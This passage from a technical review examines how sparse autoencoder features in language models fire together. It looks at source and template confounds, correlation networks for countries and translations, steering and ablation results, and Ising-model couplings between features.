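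These figures measure how certain the agreement is, and the scores themselves are a better guide to how strong it is. With a dictionary of 16,000 features, chance agreement varies very little. If both groupings had two equal halves, random permutation would move the adjusted mutual information by only about 0.00006. A score of 0.06 would then be 954 standard deviations from chance, but would mean that only about 64% of features fell in matching halves, compared with 50% by chance. With ten equal groups, the same number of standard deviations would require a score of about 0.16.

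Both tests break the link between a feature's direction and its group but leave the documents and the counts of joint firing unchanged, so the groups are the same in the random comparisons as in the real one. If the mix of sources had created the code and mathematics group, and the features in it also had similar directions, both tests would still reject chance overwhelmingly. Li and colleagues conclude that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke". This is correct as a statement about chance, but neither test addresses whether the groups depend on the mix of sources.

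The agreement with geometry still needs an explanation. The way Li and colleagues counted cannot have made the directions similar, because the directions were fixed before anyone chose the 50,000 documents. The language model and the SAE may both have learned from text with a similar mix of sources, which is one possible explanation. Li and colleagues call for work on why the structure forms.

Li and colleagues found that features with similar directions have higher phi, but that this relationship is weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) measured how much the most active features overlapped between pairs of texts from the same domain, and found the most overlap in the middle layers. Both findings would make sense if middle layers represented the kind of text more strongly than early layers do, since features for code could then activate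 on the same text and also have partly similar directions. The findings do not rule out other connections between the features.

### Searching the corpus for correlations

Jiang and colleagues studied the Pile for a different reason. They wanted to learn about collections of text, and used SAE features as automatic labels for what the texts contain. Their SAE has 65,536 features from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each document, they took each feature's highest activation on any token and recorded only whether the feature had fired, so a document that mentions a subject once counts the same as one that mentions it a hundred times.

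A dictionary of that size has about two billion pairs of features. Jiang and colleagues searched for pairs with high NPMI and dissimilar labels. They used a text-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to measure how similar the labels were. This removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". An earlier online version, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, also describes removing very rare and very common features because their NPMI can be distorted. It recommends that a person read the texts behind the leading candidates to catch trivial pairs.

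Besides the Croatian texts with emojis, Jiang and colleagues planted baseball rules explained in slang and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. In the online version, the search recovered the planted combinations even from ten texts in 10,000. A language model given the texts directly was less reliable. When 0.2% of the texts were planted, it detected neither the Croatian nor the baseball combination in any of ten batches. At 1%, it detected the Croatian combination in one batch and the baseball combination in all ten.

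Recovering ten planted texts in 10,000 at that test's NPMI cutoff of 0.8 requires very specific features. If two equally common features fire on all ten texts, each can fire on only about ten other documents before their NPMI falls below the cutoff. An emoji feature that responds to ordinary social media posts would be far too common. The planted correlations also come from a shared source by design, because the same ten texts contain both the Croatian and the emojis.

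On real data, Jiang and colleagues used a language-model judge to check whether the concepts themselves were correlated. They relabeled the two features of each pair separately, asked the judge whether each concept was present in a sample of the documents, and computed a new NPMI from the answers. Pairs from the SAE search generally scored higher than pairs proposed by a language model or by a topic model, which finds subjects from words that occur together.

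This guards against pairs that look correlated only because their labels are wrong. But the judge reads the documents, not the model's activations, so a high score confirms only that the concepts are correlated in the corpus. The criterion is also loose, because the judge may mark a concept as present when the text is just related to it.

Features can be much more closely associated than the concepts they represent. In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, several features for storytelling and for offensive content had an NPMI above 0.8 in a collection of chatbot responses. When a judge looked for the broader concepts, 22% of the offensive responses were narrative and 14% of the narrative responses were offensive. The post suggests that prompts used to elicit offensive content often ask for stories, which would be another common cause.

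Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, the sources of the question-and-answer pairs and the biographical pairs, make up a fairly small part of the Pile by bytes but more than a fifth of its documents. Their share was probably higher in this study, because Jiang and colleagues used only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, which excludes books and most research papers.

The judge's answers indicate how strongly software and questions are associated in the sample. Of the texts with a question-and-answer format typical of programming forums, 95% were technical discussions of software or computing infrastructure. This is expected because the description of the format mentions programming. It is more informative that 59% of the technical discussions had the format. That share would presumably be much lower in a corpus of software manuals.

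### When the source is the finding

The source of a text is a confounder for someone studying the model, but it is a useful finding for someone studying the corpus. Learning that the documents behind a correlation come from Stack Exchange suggests what to do about it, such as adding software texts in other formats. Holding the source fixed would remove what the corpus researcher wanted to find.

Jiang and colleagues can separate these questions because the model that supplies their features only reads the texts, so it need not be the model that wrote them or the one that will be trained on them. Their study of Tulu 3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, shows what is needed to go from a correlation in data to a claim about a model.

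In 10,000 examples from Tulu 3's training data, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts correlated with features for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The model that generated those examples had added the phrase because of a formatting instruction. At this stage, the correlation was a property of the dataset and had a known common cause.

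Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts that varied several properties, including whether a problem had multiple parts and whether it involved a character. Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, particularly on multi-part problems with a character, and sometimes used it on coding problems too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it. The co-activations suggested what to test, but the evidence about Tulu 3 came from its responses to these prompts, so it doesn't show whether any two features inside the model are connected.

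### Recomputing the groups within each subset

The study by Li and colleagues did not control for the source of the text. To hold the source fixed, one would split the documents by their Pile labels, compute a separate table of phi values for each subset, cluster each table, and compare the results with the original groups. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

The original sample would be too uneven for this comparison. As the first table shows, 50,000 random documents include thousands from GitHub but only about 30 from the European Parliament, so a better design would draw the same number of documents from every subset. Many code features will hardly ever fire in court opinions, so the comparison should cover only features that fire often enough in a subset for phi to be meaningful, and a report should state how many were left out.

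If the groups disappear, with most phi values close to zero inside each subset, then the original groups would describe how the Pile mixes its sources, and a corpus with a different mix should give different groups. The original groups could still help identify what kind of text a block comes from, but they would not be evidence that code features are more closely related to one another than their shared source alone would explain.

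If the same groups appeared in most subsets, the source labels could not fully explain them, though a finer context within each subset still could. Gao and colleagues describe Stack Exchange as covering subjects from programming to gardening to Buddhism, so a code group within that subset might come from mixing its sites. A code group within GitHub would be harder to explain this way, although GitHub also contains different programming languages and kinds of file. Joint encoding and direct relations between earlier features would become more plausible, but telling them apart would require other experiments.

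Each subset could also produce different groups, such as legal subjects in court opinions and medical specialties in biomedical papers. That would suggest that clustering picks up the most prominent distinctions in whatever texts are supplied. The original groups might also survive only in part. Code features may stay together within GitHub while mathematics features form their own group elsewhere. The original pairing of code with mathematics would then need a separate explanation. Formatting is one possible explanation, since the ArXiv papers in the Pile are written in LaTeX, a typesetting language full of commands and brackets.

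A complementary test would shuffle each feature's records among whole documents from the same subset, as in the constructed corpus, and then cluster the shuffled table. If the shuffled table produced the same groups as the original, the mix of subsets would be enough to produce them. Evidence of any additional ties between features would have to come from differences between the real and shuffled tables.

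The nearest published work is *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, which builds its co-occurrence graph from a single biology textbook. Groups still form even though all the text comes from one source, and they follow the book's chapters and, less clearly, its subchapters. The groups matched the book's structure best when the study counted joint firing within sentences or paragraphs. This resembles the outcome in which each subset has its own groups, with chapters in place of the Pile's sources.

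The study's feature selection weakens the comparison. It began with features that were common in the biology book, more typical of it than of history and geology textbooks, or concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters. A language feature that appears evenly throughout the book was therefore less likely to be selected than one confined to the chapter on the endocrine system. Some of the agreement with the chapters may come from this selection, and repeating the analysis without the concentration criterion would show how much.

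## Prompts from one template: feature networks for countries and translations

The studies of the Pile counted how often features fired together over thousands of documents. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, instead correlated features across the tokens of one short prompt. They wanted to find groups of features that represent a concept such as China or a relation such as "capital city of", and to change the model's answers by manipulating those groups. Using a single text rules out correlations created by a mix of sources, but the prompt's wording can still create them, and each prompt followed a fixed template with one word left free.

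### From a prompt to a network

The model was again Gemma 2 2B, with an SAE of 16,384 features at each of its 26 layers. The three tasks were to name the capital, currency or main language of ten countries; to translate 11 English words into Spanish, French or German; and to transform eight English verbs, for example into the past tense. The model answered every prompt correctly. A prompt about China's capital is about 32 tokens long. It gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia in three sentences of the same form and ends with "The capital city of China is".

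Deng and colleagues built a network for each prompt in four steps:

1. At each layer, they kept every feature that was among the five most active on at least one token.
2. For each pair of kept features in adjacent layers, they computed the Pearson correlation of the two activations across the prompt's tokens and drew an edge if it exceeded 0.9.
3. They removed features that fire on more than 1% of the tokens in a large corpus, using figures from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. They also removed features with no remaining edge.
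4. They split the rest into connected components, which are sets of features joined by unbroken chains of edges.

Each edge points from the earlier layer to the later one, but this direction comes only from the order of the layers.

To find the components that mattered, they set a component's features to zero during the model's run and measured how far the predictions for the next token moved. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ before the ablation and $Q(v)$ its probability afterward,

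$$D = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

$D$ is zero if the ablation doesn't change the model's output probabilities. If the model gave "Beijing" 90% and "Shanghai" 10%, and the ablation changed both to 50%, $D$ would be 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

For most prompts, two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest. KL divergence measures only how much the predictions change, so Deng and colleagues also looked at the predicted words. Removing the China component changed the top answer for China's capital from Beijing (97%) to Madrid (39%), followed by Warsaw and Rome. When they removed the capital component instead, no word exceeded 12%, and "China" ranked just ahead of "Beijing". They chose the components by hand based on results like these, and for translations and verbs they combined several components into one group.

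### Correlation across 32 tokens

Let features A and B fire only on the token "China", with activations $a$ and $b$, in a prompt of $T$ tokens. Their correlation is

$$r = \frac{ab - ab/T}{\sqrt{(a^2 - a^2/T)\,(b^2 - b^2/T)}} = 1$$

The activations and the prompt's length cancel out, so the result is exactly 1 regardless of how the two features are related. They may respond to the same word for unrelated reasons, as with "Java", and still get an edge.

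In an extreme case, each of the 32 tokens has its own five features at every layer, and these fire nowhere else in the prompt. Every pair of adjacent layers would then have 32 × 25 = 800 perfect correlations, and the network would split into 32 components, one for each token. It would look highly organized but would only reproduce the list of tokens in the prompt.

Two features can get an edge without matching perfectly. If A also fires on "Peru", at 30% of its strength on "China", its correlation with B is still 0.96. At 50%, the correlation is 0.89, just below the threshold. A shuffle test helps little, because a feature that fires on one token lands on any given token in one of every 32 shuffles on average. Even a perfect correlation between two such features therefore has a p-value of about 0.03, and a network like this involves thousands of pairs.

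### What the template and the density filter leave in place

The three example sentences in each prompt are a partial control. A feature that fires equally on all four country names has a correlation of 0.48 with a China-only feature, so general country features should not join the China component directly. But China is always the fourth country in its prompt, so a feature that fires on the fourth country, whichever it is, has a correlation of 1 with a China-only feature. Pooling the tokens of all ten capital prompts would lower that correlation to about 0.31 and separate the two features.

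The template's words also create groups of features. "Capital" appears in all four sentences, so features that respond to it share a pattern of four peaks. A component built from these features might represent the relation between a country and its capital, or just the word "capital".

The density filter removes features that fire on a wide range of text, which could otherwise connect unrelated parts of the network. When Deng and colleagues ablated these features in preliminary experiments, the output became incoherent, so they do matter to the model. The filter leaves rare features, which are the most likely to fire on only one token if they fire at all in a short prompt. For example, a feature that fires independently on 0.5% of tokens, and at least once in a 32-token prompt, has a 92% chance of firing exactly once in that prompt. Repeated words in a template lower this figure, but the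 density filter still does not protect against token cues.

Deng and colleagues checked whether components recurred. The leading China components from the capital and currency prompts were identical, and the language components from the China and Nigeria prompts differed by only a few edges. For countries and translations, they therefore defined each concept and each relation by the features common to all its prompts. This removes features that depend on one particular question, but keeps any that depend on the word "China" or on its place after three example countries, because all the China prompts share both.

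### Steering with another template

For steering, Deng and colleagues switched to a direct question, such as "What is the capital city of China?" They gave no examples and limited the answer to one or two words. They set the component for the concept in the question to zero and raised the features of another component to a fixed share of their highest recorded activation. When they removed the China component and raised the Nigeria one, the expected answer was Abuja. They steered relations in the same way, and then concepts and relations together. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the expected answer.

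| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Word translation | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Verb transformation | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The country results are strong evidence that the groups influence answers about particular countries. When Deng and colleagues raised the Nigeria component in a question about China's language, the model's top answer was "English", as expected for Nigeria, at 71%. Yoruba and Igbo, two other languages of Nigeria, were among the four tokens ranked next, which a general push toward "English" would not explain. Rates for country facts were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 0.93, 0.97 and 0.92.

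The averages for verbs combine an 81% success rate for steering toward a verb's first letter with a 0% rate for steering toward its synonym, antonym or past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that the last three relations may lack a dedicated group of features, or that attention may handle them.

All these rates are best cases, because Deng and colleagues chose the steering strengths that gave the highest success in the same evaluation. Concept steering for countries succeeded 96% of the time at a strength of 0.10 but only 54% at 0.20. In 12 of the 270 combinations of question and target country, success required no change of answer, because France, Germany and Spain share the euro, and Nigeria, the UK and the US all have English as the expected language.

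The change of template shows that the groups can influence answers without the three example sentences. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the groups to answer a direct question, because steering can activate features that would otherwise be inactive.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether removing a group damaged other abilities. Ablating the country components left accuracy at 100% for other country questions and for verbs, but reduced it to 93% for translation. Ablating the translation components did not affect the other two tasks, but reduced accuracy on other translations to 83%. The verb components were much less specific, and removing them reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% on every task. General damage to the model therefore explains the country results poorly, but plausibly explains part of the verb results.

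For country facts, Deng and colleagues also compared each full group with its single most influential feature. Steering with that one feature succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together. They conclude that populations of features represent the concepts. The full groups do steer better, but one feature produces most of the success, so many of the other members may add little.

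They did not report a comparison with random groups of the same size. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used such a control for features involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt. It ablated 20 random sets, matched to the selected features in how often and how strongly they fired, and found that the selected features had a larger effect on accuracy. For the China component, the most useful random sets would come from other features that fire on "China". If those steered equally well, the correlation network would add nothing to a list of features active on that token.

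### Components without matching labels

Deng and colleagues could not have found all of these groups by searching feature descriptions. None of the components from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain, yet steering toward Spain produced the expected answer 78% of the time. Some components for "beautiful" included features described as about Scotland, and some for translation languages included features with descriptions related to programming.

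Other studies have found similar problems with labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested related features on words chosen to fit each feature's label, and no feature responded clearly more to its own words than to the other features' words. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generated texts similar to those that activate a feature and found that many interpretable features often failed to fire on them. A label can therefore be too broad or too narrow, so a group without a Spain label may still be related to Spain.

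Steering gives better evidence of what a group represents, and sometimes shows that researchers have mislabeled it. When Deng and colleagues steered past-tense questions about "break" and "hide" toward "sink", the model answered "sought" and "slid". They suggest that the supposed "sink" component may represent words that begin with "s".

### Links inside a component

Successful steering shows that a group affects the output. It does not show that the members affect one another or that each of them is needed. Three features, A in an early layer, B in a middle layer and C in a late one, might all fire on "China" under any of these arrangements:

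| Arrangement | Removing A weakens B and C | Removing A alone changes the answer | Removing C alone changes the answer | Removing all three changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B, which drives C, which drives the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The word triggers all three, but only C affects the answer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The word triggers all three, and any one is enough | No | No | No | Yes |

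All three arrangements produce the same co-activation network and the same result when someone removes the whole group. Steering the whole group does not distinguish them either, because it sets the members directly at every layer, so C gets its new value whether or not A would have influenced it.

The missing test is to change one feature in a network and record the others. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on the same model and the same family of SAEs. For a feature active at the end of a layer, they looked for features with a similar direction in the layer's input, its attention output and its MLP output. They then subtracted the closest match from the model's activity and checked whether the later feature stopped firing. It did so more often than when they removed a feature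 chosen at random from the five closest.

To test the edges of the China component, a researcher would choose pairs of features by correlation instead of direction and remove the earlier feature in each pair. As a control, they would remove another feature that fires equally strongly on "China" but lies outside the component. If both removals weaken the later feature by the same amount, the edge adds no evidence of a link beyond the shared token.

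Some edges would probably pass this test only because they join two copies of the same feature in different layers. The SAEs take as input the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and earlier work cited by Laptev and colleagues found that most features there change little from layer to layer. Removing the earlier copy would weaken the later one, but only because the model carries the information forward. Comparing the directions of the two features would identify such pairs.

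### Removing members one at a time

Deng and colleagues ablated individual features in the components and measured the change in the model's predictions. In the components for capital, currency and language, the effect tended to grow in later layers, while for translation languages it was larger in earlier layers. A change in probabilities does not mean that a feature is necessary, because the correct answer may still be ranked first.

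The opposite error is to conclude that a feature doesn't matter because removing it has little effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains that ablation understates a feature's role when the model can recover the same information from another token. In a task where GPT-2 had to identify the person receiving an object, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that 15 name features each contributed, but the model was still correct on 98% of prompts when all 15 were ablated together.

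Removing features in different combinations can reveal effects that removing them one at a time misses. Suppose an answer is correct (1) if either A or B is present and wrong (0) if both are absent. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the answer wrong. If all four combinations are equally likely, the best formula that adds separate effects for A and B accounts for two thirds of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third.

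Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this remainder by removing random subsets of the 16 most active features at one layer and token. It was often small, with a median of about 2% for subject-verb agreement in the open model Mistral 7B, but adding effects for pairs still improved the ranking of new combinations in all 18 settings. The same method could show which members of the China component are redundant. It would not show that they drive one another, because the effects of the features that Ma and colleagues removed interacted even though features in the same layer cannot drive one another.

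### Varying templates and token positions

Evidence from circuits (the parts of a model and the connections between them that carry out a task) suggests that a single template is a narrow basis for a claim about a concept. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found two groups of templates for subject-verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 had almost no overlap. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that some attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, the units that move information between tokens, can perform their role differently even between very similar templates.

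The circuit found can also depend on the position of the item a prompt asks about. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave models lists of objects in boxes and asked what a particular box contained. In one model, a circuit found with questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the model's performance on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Across four tasks and three models, only 43 of 136 pairs of prompt variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant.

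Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for copying a sequence, using prompts with either common or rare words. The circuits looked different, but they worked on each other's prompts, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. The study varied word frequency rather than templates, but the lesson also applies to feature groups. Researchers should test whether a group from one template works in another, as Deng and colleagues did, and not only compare the groups' members.

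These circuits consist of attention heads and MLPs, not SAE features, but SAE features also depend on the surrounding text. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied a request by adding context, changing its format or making small local edits. In all 27 SAEs they tested, changing the context or format shifted the active features more than the local edits did. A component built from one template may therefore omit features that the model uses in other templates.

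A stronger version of the country experiment would rebuild the networks from several templates and move the queried country from last place to first. Features that respond to whichever country is listed last would then fire on a different name, while features for China should still fire on "China". Some prompts could also replace the name with "the country whose largest city is Shanghai". Features that represent the country should still fire on these prompts, perhaps on a later token, but features that respond only to the word "China" should not.

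## Features that encode one quantity: conditioning on the rest of the dictionary

In Gemma 2 2B, one SAE feature responds to "some of" and another to "all of", and the phrase "most of" activates both. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) found the pair in a cluster of features that often fire on the same token. Together, these features appear to encode one quantity, how much of a group the phrase refers to. A later study held the rest of the dictionary fixed to try to distinguish such clusters from features that merely share a context.

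### Mixtures that track a meaning

Clarke and colleagues studied SAEs with 768 to 49,152 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and SAEs with about 16,000 features for four layers of Gemma 2 2B. They counted how often each pair of features fired on the same token and scored the pair by Jaccard similarity. They then removed weak links, choosing the cutoff so that the largest connected group had at most 200 features. In Gemma, the marker that opens a text made many features fire together and would have dominated the network, so they excluded such special tokens.

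Every feature in the "some of" cluster fires on the token "of". One fires throughout, while the others depend on the surrounding words. When the "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature, the text tends to be "many of", and when it is weaker, "almost all of". A shared response to "of" cannot explain this change in their relative strength, because the word is the same in every case. Clarke and colleagues sorted the phrases by hand and did not intervene on the features, so they did not test whether the model uses what the mixture encodes.

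One cluster of GPT-2 features covers senses of "how". A clear statement of degree, such as "how difficult this issue is", mainly activates one feature, while "how I train you", which could be a question or a statement, activates several. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this co-activation may represent the model's uncertainty between readings.

Clusters of this kind can miss members. The GPT-2 SAE contains a feature for May, but the cluster for months does not include it, and a Gemma cluster for number words lacks the feature for "one". Features that divide a range among themselves are unlikely to fire together. The features for days of the week ended up in one cluster because each fired alongside a shared "hub" feature, which was active on day names without a leading space.

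Clusters became smaller and rarer as the SAEs grew. Some of this decline is expected because each feature fires less often in a larger dictionary. If 30 features fire on each token in both the smallest and the largest GPT-2 dictionary, the average feature in the largest fires 64 times less often, and two independent features fire together about 4,000 times less often. But Clarke and colleagues found that pairs that fire together more often than independence predicts also became less common. They suggest that a small SAE has to combine "red" with "circle", while a large one can give "red circle" its own feature.

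A larger SAE might also divide one quantity among more features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats training as an allocation problem, in which an SAE with $N$ features gives $n_i$ of them to quantity $i$ so as to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is how often the quantity occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the reconstruction error that remains. With a larger $N$, each feature may cover a narrower part of the range and overlap less with its neighbors. Smaller clusters would then be compatible with just as much joint encoding.

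### An Ising model of the dictionary

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for features that avoid each other as well as features that fire together. They used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ fires on a token and $s_i = -1$ if it is silent. The model gives each on/off pattern of the whole dictionary the probability

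$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ adjusts how often feature $i$ fires. A positive coupling $J_{ij}$ raises the probability of patterns in which $i$ and $j$ agree, and a negative one lowers it. A feature that fires on almost every token can therefore have a large field and weak couplings.

With all other features held fixed, the terms without $s_i$ cancel:

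$$P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{the rest}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big[-2\,(h_i + \sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}s_j)\big]}$$

If $J_{ij}$ is zero, $s_j$ drops out of this formula, so $i$ and $j are conditionally independent, meaning that $j$ gives no information about $i$ once the state of every other feature is known. If $J_{ij}$ is not zero, switching $j$ on multiplies the odds that $i$ fires by $e^{4J_{ij}}$. Zeros in the inverse covariance matrix have the same meaning for normally distributed data, but SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative, so Bhalla and colleagues needed a model for binary data.

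Fitting the model exactly would require a sum over all $2^{512}$ on/off patterns of a 512-feature dictionary, so Bhalla and colleagues maximized the pseudo-likelihood instead. This method uses the formula above to predict each feature from all the others and looks for the fields and couplings that give the best predictions overall. A penalty sets weak couplings to zero, and its strength is chosen by a statistical criterion that weighs fit against the number of couplings. They then ran a community-detection algorithm on the absolute values of $J$, so that strong negative couplings joined features just as strong positive ones did. Finally, they checked whether the activations in each group varied mainly along a few dimensions.

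### What the signs mean

Suppose a model represents temperature along a curve. An SAE could cover the curve with a few features that all fire at every temperature, and their couplings would be positive. It could also give each feature its own stretch of the curve, so that the features exclude one another and their couplings are negative. In the intermediate case, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution, several redundant features cover each stretch, so neighbors have positive couplings and distant features have negative ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the usual SAE objective does nothing to keep such a group together, because its sparsity penalty treats the features of an input as independent.

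The best argument for conditioning is that it can help detect rare features that exclude each other. For example, a million tokens might include 7,000 names of days, 1,000 for each day, with each of seven features firing on a different day's name. If the Monday and Friday features were independent, they would fire together on about one token in the million, so finding no joint firings is only weak evidence that they exclude each other. But if another feature fires on every day name, we can condition on it. Among the 7,000 tokens where it fires, independence would predict 7,000 × 1/7 × 1/7, or about 143 joint firings. Finding none is strong evidence of exclusion, which a score based on joint firing alone would probably miss.

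Conditioning can also remove a link between features that belong together. Most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B had features for both the decade and the last digit of a year. If years are spread evenly, the decade does not help predict the digit. Conditioning on a third feature that indicates a year is present then leaves zero coupling between "the 1920s" and "ends in 5", even though together they identify 1925. The algorithm could still group them, but only through their links to other features.

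### A test on 48 known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They made 48 shapes, six versions each of eight types that included circles, spheres and helices, and placed each at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. For every sample, they drew four shapes, picked a random point on each, and added the points together with a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 features on two million samples, varying the number of features that could fire at once from 3 to 25.

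The couplings formed blocks that matched the shapes, most clearly when about 8 to 16 features could fire at once. The SAE shared features between shapes and the blocks were weak when fewer could fire, while the features of one shape split into several blocks when more could. Bhalla and colleagues could also reconstruct the geometry of all eight types from the recovered groups.

This is good evidence that the method can find features that represent the same shape. It is a poor test of whether the method can separate these features from others whose concepts merely appear together, because the four shapes in each sample were drawn uniformly at random. Any two shapes appeared together in about 0.53% of samples, slightly less than the 0.69% expected under independence. A harder test would make particular circles and helices appear together in most samples and check whether their features still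 formed separate blocks.

### Nine features from Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of the Pile. They studied nine concepts, six of them with a fixed template such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside". The model's activations varied smoothly with the concept's value. When they moved the activation from the average for one temperature toward the average for the next, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" also changed smoothly. This supports the claim that the model uses the quantity, but it does not test any group of SAE features, because they computed the directions from the activations themselves.

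To compare ways of grouping features, they took colors, days and temperature, chose the three leading features for each, and scored all pairs by five measures:

- the cosine similarity of the features' directions;
- conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature fires when the other does;
- the Pearson correlation of their activations;
- pointwise mutual information;
- the Ising coupling.

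Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three concepts more clearly than cosine similarity and Pearson correlation did. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that group membership depends on when features fire, not on their directions.

The test covered only nine features, which make nine pairs within a concept and 27 between concepts, and the results were compared by eye. Conditional co-activation ignores the rest of the dictionary but did about as well as the Ising model, so this test gives no evidence that the extra conditioning helps. The task was also easy because color codes, weekdays and temperatures seldom need to appear in the same sentence. Temperatures and wind speeds would be a harder test because they appear together in weather reports but are different quantities.

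The prompt templates are a further confounder. All the color prompts contained the words "The hex code", so features chosen for colors shared a template as well as a concept. Repeating the comparison with features chosen from ordinary sentences about colors would show whether the template affects the result.

Bhalla and colleagues also ran the full procedure without specifying any concepts, on an SAE with 32,768 features. It recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The new group is a useful hypothesis, but shared context could also produce it, since scientific papers often mention error, precision and uncertainty close together. One could check whether the same features track degrees of uncertainty in weather forecasts or court opinions.

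### Conditioning on a context

The invented corpus of code and prose shows which contexts the Ising model can remove. Features A and B are independent within each kind of text, but over the whole corpus the odds that B fires are 3.14 times as high when A fires as when A is silent. With only these two features in the model, the coupling is

$$J_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{4}\ln 3.14 \approx 0.29$$

If we add a third feature, M, that fires on every block of code and never on prose, $J_{AB}$ becomes zero because A and B are independent given M. The misleading link between A and B is replaced by a coupling of 0.87 between each of them and M, which represents the context.

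Real features are less exact. Suppose M fires on 80% of code blocks and 5% of prose blocks, independently of A and B within each kind of text. The Ising model that matches all the firing rates and joint firing rates then has the following coupling:

| Features in the model | Coupling of A and B |
|---|---|
| A and B only | 0.29 |
| A, B and a feature that marks 80% of code and 5% of prose | 0.14 |
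| A, B and a feature that marks code exactly | 0 |

The value of 0.14 does not show how much the coupling depends on M. The coupling would be 0.04 among blocks where M fires, nearly all of which are code, and 0.49 among blocks where M does not fire, because A and B are then the best remaining evidence that a block is code. An Ising model contains only pairwise terms, so it has a single coupling for A and B whether or not M fires. Bhalla and colleagues cite work by Schneidman and colleagues, who found that pairwise interactions explained most of the joint activity in groups of neurons, but the same may not hold for SAE features.

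A dictionary can represent a context without any feature dedicated to it. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), features that fired near each other in 512 Pile documents formed groups for subjects such as sports, clinical studies and family. Information about each subject was spread across its group. In the invented corpus, suppose ten more features fire at the same rates as A and B, on 40% of code blocks and 2% of prose blocks. Each is an unreliable sign of code, but the ten together are enough to classify most blocks as code or prose. Conditioning on all ten removes about 89% of the covariance between A and B, on average. In a large dictionary, broad contexts such as code may therefore contribute little to the couplings. Narrow contexts that few features represent, such as a particular template or website, pose a greater risk of confounding.

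Conditioning can also remove covariance between features that do encode one quantity. Suppose we replace "code" in the same calculation with "a temperature above 90 degrees", and A, B and the other ten features are redundant detectors of such temperatures. The firing rates and arithmetic stay the same, so conditioning again removes about 89% of the covariance. On/off patterns alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. The Ising model separates pairs that the rest of the dictionary explains from pairs that it does not. Treating the second kind as features on the same curve requires a further assumption. Evidence from outside the patterns would help, such as whether a coupling persists across sources of text, or whether the features' activations follow the value of the quantity.

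### A fixed number of active features

A zero coupling corresponds to conditional independence only if every on/off pattern has a nonzero probability. The SAEs in the test with 48 shapes violate this condition. They are TopK SAEs, which keep the $K$ largest activations and set the others to zero, so exactly $K$ features fire on every input. The state of any one feature is therefore determined by the others, since it fires if $K-1$ of them fire and is off if $K$ of them do.

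With a fixed number of active features, the sum of $s_i s_j$ over all pairs is also the same for every allowed pattern. Adding a constant to all the couplings therefore changes none of the probabilities, so a coupling of zero has no special meaning. Without a penalty, a pseudo-likelihood fit could predict each feature perfectly by making every coupling strongly negative. The penalty prevents this by keeping few couplings nonzero, but which couplings are zero then depends partly on the penalty. This matters because negative couplings are supposed to indicate tiling. The problem should be milder for the groups in Llama, where Bhalla and colleagues used a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the total number of active features over a batch of tokens but lets the number on each token vary.

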